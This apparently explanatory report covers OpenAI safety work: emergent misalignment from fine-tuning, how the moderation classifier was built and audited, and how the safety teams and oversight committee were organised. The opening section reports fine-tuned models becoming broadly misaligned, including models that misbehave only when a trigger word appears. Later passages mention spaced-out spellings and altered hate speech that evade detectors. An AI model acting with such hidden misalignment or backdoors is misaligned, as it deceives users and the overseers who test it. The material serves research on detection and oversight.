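OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers an explanation based on a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened the pattern. Increasing it artificially made an ordinary model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. The 2026 persona paper found similar results with a related method, cutting broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero by blocking such a pattern throughout fine-tuning. Together these experiments are good evidence that such patterns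 help cause misalignment.

Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller open models on 13 training datasets and found large changes in some of them, with no clear link to size. The difference may come from the data, since Schreiber and Goldstein mostly used insecure code and Domingues and colleagues used a much wider range. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions but shifted towards discrimination on a larger test. Customers therefore can't assume that a small model is safe or that a short test will detect the damage.

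Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues had followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and doubted that stopping early would be enough, because the model was still improving at the task after the misalignment began. Schreiber and Goldstein's result covers more models and is the more useful guide, but in the other two runs, avoiding misalignment meant losing more of what the model had learned.

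Another possible remedy is more training on good examples. OpenAI's researchers brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0% misaligned answers with 120 examples of secure code. But in their own experiments for *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that such rapid repairs largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length, so a model still needs to be tested again after a quick repair.

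### OpenAI's checks and the end of the service

During the 2021 beta, OpenAI asked customers to contact it before releasing a fine-tuned model, partly to discuss safety, which could work for a small number of customers. When the company opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, it screened training data automatically with its moderation endpoint and a system based on GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. By 2025, customers could also use reinforcement learning to fine-tune o4-mini, a reasoning model. This service was moderated by default, according to the Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*.

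Screening the data can catch a customer who uploads threats or hate. It is much less likely to catch data that causes emergent misalignment, such as bad car-maintenance advice, which contains no hate, sex or violence. A developer also has to test the finished model on subjects far from the customer's task. Even these tests can miss problems, because Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the request contained a particular word.

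OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027. Sawers (2026) linked the decision to newer models, which need less fine-tuning. By contrast, the first product from Weng's next company, Thinking Machines Lab, was Tinker, which helps developers fine-tune open models (Fortune, 2026).

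## Building a classifier for harmful text: the moderation endpoint

OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint in 2022 to help customers catch harmful text. It scores text for each kind of harm, such as hate or self-harm, and the customer decides what to do with text that scores high. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind the service. Weng is last of the paper's eight authors, but she is credited in a note as an equal contributor with Todor Markov and Chong Zhang. The note is better evidence of her contribution than the author lists on the robotics papers, which are alphabetical.

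OpenAI also trains its language models to decline harmful requests, but a separate classifier can score text from any source, and customers can apply their own rules to the scores. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) note in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* that OpenAI used its moderation service to clean data while developing GPT-4.

### Why rare cases shaped the design

Most text that reaches OpenAI's API is harmless. In one sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and threatening hate in 0.017%, or 170 prompts in a million. Cases this rare cause trouble even for a classifier that looks accurate. For example, a hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of the threatening hate and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other prompts would flag 153 prompts in a million correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

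| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 170 | 153 |
| Everything else | 999,830 | 9,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,151 |

Only 153 of the 10,151 flags (1.5%) are right. Someone checking the flagged prompts would read about 65 harmless ones for every threat. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 6,500.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, so the team used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC combines the results at every threshold into one score from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. Random guessing scores about the category's share of the data, which is close to zero for a rare category.

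Rarity also makes it hard to collect training examples. In a second sample of production traffic (the text customers send through the API), 0.03% of texts contained threatening hate. A random sample of 2,000 texts would contain about 0.6 cases on average, so people could label all 2,000 without finding one example to train the classifier on.

### Categories and severity levels

Before anyone could label text, the team had to define what counted as harmful. It chose five categories and divided three of them by severity.

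| Category | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Content involving minors; acts that could be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Medical or sex-education material |
| Hate | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes | Neutral mentions of a group; quoting hate in order to comment on it |
| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
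| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support | |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people, or make harassment more likely | |

The classifier gives eight scores, five for the main categories and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI at first left harassment out of the public endpoint because that category still needed work.

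Separate scores for the worst content let a customer treat a call to kill the members of a group differently from a claim that they are dishonest. The finer categories also reduced disagreement among labellers.

No set of definitions suits every customer. For example, a novelist may have good reason to write "I will kill you", which counts as violence under these rules. Markov and colleagues also acknowledged that much of their data came from an American context and that they had designed the categories to fit that context.

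The classifier is a small GPT model. The team replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each score. This reduced interference between the categories more than a single shared network did. The finished model produces only scores and can't write text.

### Labelling rules and audits

Outside contractors labelled the text, and OpenAI's own auditors checked samples of their work. When the rules were vague, annotators had to rely on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels gave the classifier conflicting training data. The team met regularly to discuss borderline cases, then rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and more examples.

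Measuring the quality of the labels was difficult because harmful text is so rare. In a random sample of production traffic, 96.57% of texts were safe. A careless annotator who marked everything safe would therefore agree with a careful auditor about 97% of the time. To avoid this, the auditors picked 20 texts in each category. Annotators had labelled ten of them harmful, which could expose false alarms. The classifier had given the other ten a probability above 50%, which could expose harm that an annotator had missed. The team then scored the annotators with F1:

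F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An annotator who never raised a false alarm but found only 10% of the harmful texts would score 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.55.

The team also used classifiers to find wrong labels. From time to time it split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used each to score the other half. It flagged texts whose scores did not match their labels. Auditors checked some of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of those checked had wrong labels, annotators relabelled the whole flagged set.

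Annotators had to read a lot of disturbing text. According to Markov and colleagues, counsellors vetted them before they started, the contractors offered mental health support, and annotators could withdraw at any time. This is OpenAI's own description of its contractors, with no figures on how many annotators used the support or withdrew.

### Finding rare cases with active learning

*Active learning* means letting the current model pick which new examples people should label, so that they find rare cases sooner. Each round worked like this:

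1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic and mask personal information.
2. Score every text with the latest classifier.
3. Select some texts at random, some with a high score in at least one category, and some with a score close to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
4. Combine these texts and adjust the mix so that no single source dominates.
5. Have people label them, add them to the training data and train the next classifier.

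High-scoring texts are the most likely to be harmful, and texts the classifier is uncertain about help it learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text. The random texts keep part of the data similar to real traffic. They are also the only way to find kinds of harm that the current classifier scores near zero.

To adjust the mix, the team grouped texts by their metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. For example, if the texts were grouped by customer, a customer with 10,000 texts would get only 10 times the weight of one with 100.

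Markov and colleagues compared the method with purely random selection. Both runs started with the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, the team scored 500,000 production texts, selected about 2,000 and had people label them.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
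| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Any harm | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

At these rates, 2,000 texts chosen by active learning contain about 13 cases of threatening hate, compared with 0.6 in a random selection of the same size. Finding 13 by random selection would mean labeling roughly 45,000 texts.

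Active learning's overall advantage is well established, because it found about 2,400 harmful texts and random selection found about 200. It also improved the classifier more in every category. The ratio of 22 for threatening hate is much less certain. Three rounds of random selection gave about 6,000 texts, of which only about two (0.03%) were threatening hate, so one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio considerably.

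### Synthetic examples

Active learning needs a working classifier to start, but the team had trouble finding public data on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so it used GPT-3 to write some. In one template, the team asked for a forum post about self-harm from a friend's point of view, with average writing and some errors. To vary the results, a program filled in details such as when the events happened and an unrelated word that the post had to include. The team also banned the phrase "self-harm" in the template, presumably so that the classifier would not learn to look only for that phrase.

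Some categories still had too few examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, the team put a few harmful examples into a prompt, generated similar texts and sent them to annotators.

The team also used synthetic text to reduce bias. An earlier version of the classifier had confidently labelled "black women" as hateful. The team wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". The sentence is hateful about the group but not about the blanket, so the classifier can learn from such pairs that neither "black" nor "selfish" is hateful alone.

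Adding 69,000 of these examples to the public training data raised the average AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The team trained each version three times, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Scores also rose for threatening hate, from 0.393 to 0.570, and for sexual content involving minors, from 0.592 to 0.779. The score for self-harm rose only from 0.063 to 0.086, and the score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093.

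In another experiment, the team generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and assumed that each was harmful or harmless according to its prompt. Training on them made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspected that the wrong labels in the synthetic data did more damage because their existing dataset was already large and carefully labelled.

### Adapting public data to real traffic

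Public datasets contained plenty of labelled text, but classifiers trained on them did badly on production traffic. Many public examples were short texts from Twitter or Wikipedia, while prompts to GPT-3 were usually much longer and often included several examples of the task.

To reduce the mismatch, the team used *domain-adversarial training*, which discourages a classifier from relying on differences between two sources of text. The system has three parts. A feature extractor, f_z, turns a text x into a list of numbers. A classification head, f_c, turns that list into harm scores. A critic, f_d, turns the same list into a single number meant to separate public text from production text. The gap between the two sources is

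L_d = | average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production texts |

and the whole system has the objective

minimize over θ_z and θ_c: L_c + λ × (maximum over θ_d of L_d)

Here θ_z, θ_c and θ_d are the weights of the three parts. L_c is the ordinary classification loss, which is high when the harm scores don't match the labels, and λ sets how much the gap counts. The team used λ = 0.01.

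Training adjusts the critic to make the gap as large as possible, and adjusts the feature extractor to keep the gap small while the harm scores stay accurate. If even the best critic can't separate the two sources, the features contain little information about where a text came from, so what the classifier learned from tweets is more likely to work on prompts. The team kept every weight in the critic between −0.01 and 0.01, because otherwise the critic could widen the gap just by scaling up its output.

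Training the critic requires labels for where each text came from but not for whether it is harmful, so the team could use 100,000 unlabelled production texts. The team compared classifiers trained with and without this method at three stages of the project. Each cell below gives the AUPRC without the method, then with it.

| Category | 90,000 public texts | Plus 69,000 synthetic texts | Plus 60,000 labelled production texts |
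|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 → 0.643 | 0.570 → 0.577 | 0.851 → 0.854 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |

Domain-adversarial training helped most when the team had only public data. Once the team had labelled production text, the method hardly changed the self-harm score and slightly lowered the hate score. Labelled production text made a much bigger difference. Without domain-adversarial training, it raised the self-harm score from 0.086 to 0.621 and the hate score from 0.551 to 0.843.

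The scores for rare categories are probably not a good guide to performance on live traffic. Markov and colleagues measured them on about 5,500 production texts. A random sample of that size would contain about five cases of self-harm and two of threatening hate, too few for reliable scores. They don't explain how they chose the texts. If they included more harmful texts than a random sample would contain, which seems likely, the scores are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

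### Looking for false cues

In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful. A classifier trained on that dataset could learn to label those 17 correctly by treating the phrase itself as hateful.

To find such cues, the team took texts that the classifier had scored as harmful and removed one piece at a time until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, leaving the words that mattered most to the score. About 97% of these words were unsafe, judging by other companies' classifiers and lists of keywords. The team read the remaining 3% and found that in some cases the score depended on punctuation. In others, almost the whole text remained, which suggested that the classifier had memorized it.

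Disguised spellings were another weakness. When someone typed a sexual insult with spaces between the letters, the classifier responded to a meaningless fragment of it. People can easily use such tricks to avoid detection.

Before each release, OpenAI staff also red-teamed the classifier to find mistakes that had not shown up in the test data. They found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" raised scores for hate and violence even in a sentence about hating black cats. The team added synthetic examples and changed the mix of training data to reduce these errors.

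Markov and colleagues wrote that the word "gay" could still raise the classifier's hate score and "her" its sexual score. Only about 5% of the training texts were not in English, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages.

### Comparison with Perspective API

The team used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to compare its classifier with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many websites used to moderate comments.

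| Test data | What the classifiers had to find | Perspective API | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test set | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| OpenAI's own test set | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| TweetEval, a set of tweets | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| TweetEval, a set of tweets | Offensive language | 0.792 | 0.702 |
| Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Reddit | Sexual content | 0.896 | 0.942 |
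| Jigsaw's comments | Hate based on identity | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Insults | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Obscenity | 0.950 | 0.835 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Threats | 0.749 | 0.614 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Toxicity | 0.977 | 0.930 |

OpenAI's classifier won all four comparisons on hate, but Perspective won five of the nine comparisons on datasets that OpenAI had not made. Each service did well on data labelled with its own categories, which Markov and colleagues took as a sign that training labels should match the intended use.

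Many of the comparisons are inexact because the two services define harm differently. OpenAI's classifier has no "toxic" category, so the team used its harassment score instead. Perspective's "threat" category does not cover graphic violence, which OpenAI counts as violence. OpenAI had also trained on half of Jigsaw's training comments, though not on the ones in the test. The results are good evidence that OpenAI's classifier was better at detecting hate, but they don't establish which service was better overall.

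### Outside audits of the text-only endpoint

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested OpenAI's endpoint and four other commercial services between March and August 2024. They sent about five million queries from datasets in which half of the texts were hateful. These were the error rates for OpenAI:

| Dataset | Type of text | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
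|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Longer comments, explicit hate | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| SBIC | Stereotypes and implied hate | 9% | 53.4% |
| ToxiGen | Implied hate, partly machine-written | 5.6% | 33.2% |

The last figure is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues also report 70.3% accuracy for OpenAI on ToxiGen, which on evenly divided data would mean that the endpoint missed about 54% of the hateful texts. That would be close to the SBIC result and would fit the audit's main finding that all five services struggled with hate that contains no slurs or obvious insults.

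The threshold was part of the problem. On three of the four datasets, OpenAI's endpoint was the best of the five at giving hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones, a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold. A customer who tested several thresholds on its own data could therefore have got better results than those in the table. Harmful text is also much rarer in real traffic than in these datasets, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

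The auditors also compared sentences that differed only in the words used for a group. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased of the five, but "gay" and "muslim" were still among the words that contributed most to its false flags on ToxiGen. The auditors read a sample of OpenAI's false flags and attributed 15% to neutral mentions of a group and 10% to slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. They judged another 10% to be hateful after all, so some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the datasets.

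*Watching the Watchers* (2024), an earlier comparison of cloud services, found similar problems. The services flagged too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, and most did not reliably detect hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people. Fiction was also a problem. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study by Mahomed and others in which OpenAI's endpoint flagged a substantial share of 3,309 plot summaries that GPT had written for popular American television shows.

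*Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) found that OpenAI's moderation model struck the best balance between missing offensive text and flagging harmless text on a set of tweets, even compared with much larger language models.

Hartmann and colleagues report no response from OpenAI. In another study, HateBench, researchers altered machine-written hate speech until detectors missed it. Becker and colleagues, who later repeated that study, say OpenAI acknowledged the original results, but they don't mention any explanation or promised fix. The audits are unlikely to have surprised OpenAI, since Markov and colleagues had already described the bias against identity words and the trouble with disguised spellings.

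### Moderating with GPT-4

The endpoint's categories are built into its weights, so changing a definition means labelling text and training again. In August 2023 Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone proposed a faster method in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). GPT-4 reads the written rules in its prompt and labels text according to them, so a company can change the rules by editing a document. The method has the following steps:

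1. Experts write a rule and label a small set of examples by hand.
2. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels.
3. The experts look at the disagreements and ask GPT-4 to explain its labels.
4. They clarify the rule and repeat the process until they are satisfied.
5. If they have a lot of text to moderate, they can use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller and cheaper model.

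Suppose a marketplace bans the sale of weapons, and its experts have marked an advertisement for kitchen knives as allowed. If GPT-4 flags the advertisement because a knife can be a weapon, the experts know that the rule needs an exception for kitchen tools. A new human moderator might have made the same mistake.

OpenAI wrote that moderating with GPT-4 could cut the time needed to develop rules from months to hours, make labels more consistent and spare moderators from reading so much disturbing text. It also warned that GPT-4 could be biased and said that people should keep checking its work. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* reported that OpenAI was already enforcing its own policies with GPT-4. Weng told Semafor that she wanted more companies to moderate this way.

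There was little published evidence for the method. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI promotes GPT-4 as a way to reduce burden*, GPT-4 did better than minimally trained human moderators but worse than well-trained ones. The method also has a weakness that OpenAI does not address in its post. Experts use the same examples to improve the rule and to check it, so agreement can rise without the rule working any better on new text. Testing the rule on a second set of examples, kept aside until the end, would reveal this.

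Later work suggests that clearer rules help some models but not others. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave language models 300 social media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, and asked whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Adding detailed definitions to the prompt improved GPT-4o's labels but worsened those of Meta's Llama 3. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so a convincing explanation is not good evidence that a model has applied the rule.

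### The 2024 model

On 26 September 2024, OpenAI released omni-moderation, a new classifier based on GPT-4o that can check images as well as text. Weng was by then vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) lists her in the acknowledgements and not among the six authors, so she probably contributed much less to this classifier than to the 2022 version.

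The text-only endpoint had grown to eleven categories, which *Digital Guardians* (2025) lists. The new model added one for advice on how to commit wrongdoing and another for such advice when it involves violence. At launch, the model could check images for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, but not for hate, harassment or sexual content involving minors.

The biggest reported improvement was in languages other than English. On OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, the new model scored 42% higher than its predecessor overall and improved in 98% of the languages. Its scores in Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages were higher than the old model's score in English. Its Telugu score was 6.4 times the old model's, which must have been very low because the metric, AUPRC, can't exceed 1. Outsiders can't check these figures because OpenAI did not publish the test.

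OpenAI also calibrated the scores. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the texts that receive 0.8 for hate break the rule against hate. This makes it easier for customers to choose a threshold. OpenAI expected scores to stay more consistent from one model to the next, which would save customers from choosing new thresholds each time.

The 2022 paper still matters for the new model. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* refers readers to it for more details.

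### The service in 2025 and 2026

The endpoint is still free. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests that customers use the results to block content, send it to a person for review or act against accounts that keep submitting harmful text. The service accepts images of up to 20 MB but does not check audio.

Customers can now also request moderation scores in the same call as a language model's answer. The model still writes its answer, so the customer's software has to check the scores before showing the answer to anyone. OpenAI also offers approved organizations a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

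The main classifier, omni-moderation, has changed much less than OpenAI's language models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Moderations* reference still listed only one dated version of it, from September 2024.

Becker and colleagues found little difference between the old and new models in detecting hate. Both had an F1 of 0.838 on the original HateBench texts, which were written by language models. The new model did much worse on posts written by people, with an F1 of 0.520, while the best of the other detectors reached 0.663. The new model's result depended heavily on the threshold. With the thresholds they chose, almost every detector wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. This problem disappeared when they used the original study's results instead, so they attributed it to their thresholds.

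Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested the new model on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. The model flagged about 2% of them and caught only 9% of the therapist responses that human readers had judged toxic or inappropriate. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful texts it caught and the share of harmless ones it let through) was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

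That result is partly due to OpenAI's definitions, since a therapist can be dismissive or give bad advice without writing anything that OpenAI classes as hate, harassment or violence. A mental health service that relied on the endpoint alone would miss most harmful responses. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on counselling data, and it caught 51% of the harmful responses. This supports the earlier finding that training labels should match the intended use.

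Chance and Chang found that the new model still often gave high hate and harassment scores to posts in which most members of the targeted group considered the use of a slur reclaimed. It also gave hate scores close to zero to many derogatory posts, especially those containing a common insult for women. More websites may soon face these errors, because Google is retiring Perspective API and OpenAI's endpoint is a likely replacement.

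## Setting up the safety systems team and deciding whom it reports to

OpenAI's applied team had built the moderation classifier alongside products that had little to do with safety. After GPT-4's launch in March 2023, the company asked Weng to rethink its safety work and combine it under one team, according to her farewell post. That team became safety systems, which works to make released models safe to use.

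### What the team did

A developer can act at several stages to make a language model safer, for example by making it less likely to tell a user how to build a bomb. OpenAI (2024) listed its measures at each stage in an update for a summit in Seoul.

1. Before training, staff can remove such instructions from the text the model will learn from.
2. In later training, they can teach the model to refuse the request.
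3. Once the model is in use, a classifier can check requests and answers.
4. Staff can watch for accounts that keep trying, and use what they find to improve the next round of training.

A problem that appears at one stage often needs a fix at another. If monitoring reveals that users are getting around a refusal, staff can block the request with a classifier immediately and correct the model's training later. This is easier when one team is responsible for both. A former employee quoted in 2025 by the newsletter Obsolete, however, said that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed" and described never being able to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

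Job advertisements give some idea of how the team divided its work. In April 2024 OpenAI was hiring for Model Safety Research, a group that looked for ways to make models follow detailed safety rules without becoming less helpful or capable. Another group, Safety Reasoning Research, taught models to reason about safety, values and cultural norms, and also had more immediate jobs, such as improving the moderation models and dealing with election misinformation. The advertisement *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering* mentions a Safety Engineering group and traces the whole team back to OpenAI's "practical alignment work and applied safety efforts". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the applied efforts included the work Weng had led since 2021.

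A fourth group, Safety Oversight Research, studied how to detect misuse and how people can keep supervising models as the models become more capable. OpenAI's advertisement for the group is undated, so it may have started after Weng left.

In her farewell post, Weng said the team had more than 80 people. Some accounts say 80 researchers, but she was counting engineers, product managers and policy experts as well as scientists. It is hard to tell how the number has changed since. In 2026 Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to an item from The Verge copied in Techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. His figure also covers the preparedness, alignment and model policy teams and several investigative groups, so it doesn't mean that Weng's team more than doubled.

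### Safety systems, preparedness and superalignment

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had three groups working on AI risk. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* sorts them by the models each group dealt with.

| Team | Main risk | Models | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Misuse, and unsafe or unreliable behaviour in everyday use | Current models | Lilian Weng |
| Preparedness | Catastrophic harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | The most capable models, including those still in development | Aleksander Mądry until July 2024 |
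| Superalignment | AI more capable than people that does not do what they intend | Future models | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike until May 2024 |

The Verge described the three teams as replacements for OpenAI's trust and safety division, in an item copied in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The division's head, Dave Willner, had stepped down in July 2023, and The Information reported that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor. Calling the teams replacements oversimplifies, because OpenAI had asked Weng to reorganize safety work after GPT-4's launch and had announced the other two teams by October, each for its own reasons.

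Superalignment had the most distant goal. In a statement written for a British government summit on AI safety, OpenAI said it planned to give Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. It also said it was adding a preparedness team because people might misuse increasingly capable models to cause severe harm.

When OpenAI announced the preparedness team, it offered $25,000 in API credits for each of the ten best ideas about how someone might misuse its models. Hundreds of people entered, and the winning ideas included blackmail, interfering with patients' medication and causing a financial crisis. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), Mądry told the US Senate that he wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements.

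In practice, the teams depended on one another. The Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), adopted that December, set the company's rules for catastrophic risk. Under these rules, the preparedness team tested models before and after the company added safeguards. Safety systems was one of the teams that proposed those safeguards, so its work could help decide whether a model passed. The preparedness team sent its findings to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which made recommendations before a release. OpenAI's leadership then made the decision, with oversight from the board of directors.

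Weng could improve a model's safeguards and argue for delaying its release, but her post did not give her a veto. Leadership could still release the model if they disagreed with her.

### More of the safety work moves under Weng

The three-team arrangement lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved superalignment in May 2024, and on 28 May the board put Weng on its new Safety and Security Committee. In July the company moved Mądry out of preparedness. In August it made Weng vice president of research and safety.

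OpenAI told staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on AI reasoning. But a person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent than his old one, according to The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry*. OpenAI made no public announcement. Obsolete noted that the change came days before several US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company, though nothing on record connects the two.

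Accounts differ on who took over preparedness. Rafieyan wrote that Weng did, as part of a wider effort to consolidate safety research under her. Obsolete named Joaquin Quiñonero Candela as the new head and reported that Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. Candela later called himself the "Former Head of Preparedness" on LinkedIn, so he clearly held the post. He most likely ran the team and reported to Weng. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a similar arrangement in December 2025, when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness who would work within Safety Systems.

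If so, Weng became responsible both for building safeguards and for the team that tested whether they were good enough. Testers and builders could work together closely, but a bad test result would reflect on the person the testers reported to. The Safety Advisory Group was some protection against this because it drew on other parts of the company.

Even then, Weng did not run all of OpenAI's safety and alignment work. John Schulman led alignment science until he left for Anthropic, a rival company, in August. Miles Brundage advised on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence. In September Altman announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. The team had seven employees when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

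Titles also don't reliably show how much influence someone had. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That would mean Weng was not, although she led the larger part of the work on released models. The remark is one anonymous person's opinion, and the person gave no example.

### The Safety and Security Committee

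The committee was advisory at first. OpenAI asked it to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September the board adopted its recommendations and also changed the committee.

| | From 28 May 2024 | From 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, who also chaired the board | Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
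| Other directors | Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, joined in June by Paul Nakasone, a retired general | D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone |
| OpenAI staff | Weng, Mądry, Schulman, Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist) | None named |
| Powers | To recommend | To oversee launches with the full board, and to delay a release until the company deals with safety concerns |

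The first version of the committee was not independent. Altman, the chief executive, was helping to advise the board on decisions his own management would make, and Fortune (2024) predicted that his role would attract scrutiny. The staff members had a similar conflict because they led departments whose work the committee was reviewing. Weng could hardly judge the safeguards neutrally, though her knowledge of them made her useful on the committee.

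The September changes removed that conflict. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that the chief executive had left the committee. Weng seems to have served on it for sixteen weeks. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders would now brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee would have regular contact with the safety teams. Weng, no longer a member, was now one of the people who might answer its questions.

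The committee's power to delay a release went well beyond its original job. But the committee depends on the company for much of its information. If managers leave a worrying result out of a briefing, the directors may never learn there was a reason to delay. Regular contact with safety staff reduces this risk if the staff feel free to contradict their managers.

The committee also reviewed the safety tests of o1, a reasoning model, and the company's criteria for releasing it. In a February report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) restated the committee's power to delay launches. The written power alone doesn't show how willing the directors would be to delay a launch that management wanted.

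### Inside research or separate from it

In the same September announcement, OpenAI said it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely. Weng's new title already combined research and safety. OpenAI was therefore moving its safety staff closer to the people who build models, while giving a committee of directors the power to delay those models.

The main argument for putting safety staff inside research is that they can act earlier. Suppose early tests show that a half-trained model gives confident but dangerous medical advice. Safety researchers who work with the training team can change the training examples or the scoring before the problem becomes harder to fix. A separate team that first sees the finished model has fewer options. It can add a classifier, ask for more training or ask the company to postpone the launch, and by then the company may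 have promised customers a date.

The people who build a model know its oddities better than a central risk team does. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also points out that such a team can become a place where warnings are filed and nobody acts on them.

The argument against having the safety team report to the manager responsible for releasing models is that this manager would settle disagreements over when a model is ready. If the team wants another two weeks of testing, the manager has a reason to refuse, and may also decide the team's budget, staffing and promotions. A safety leader who reports separately to the chief executive or the board can take the dispute to them, though they may also want an early launch.

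A company can try to get both benefits by putting safety researchers inside the research organization and giving an outside group the power to stop a release. OpenAI's arrangement after September 2024 came close to this. Such an arrangement works only if the outside group learns about serious disagreements and the researchers can report them without harming their careers.

### Johannes Heidecke's tenure

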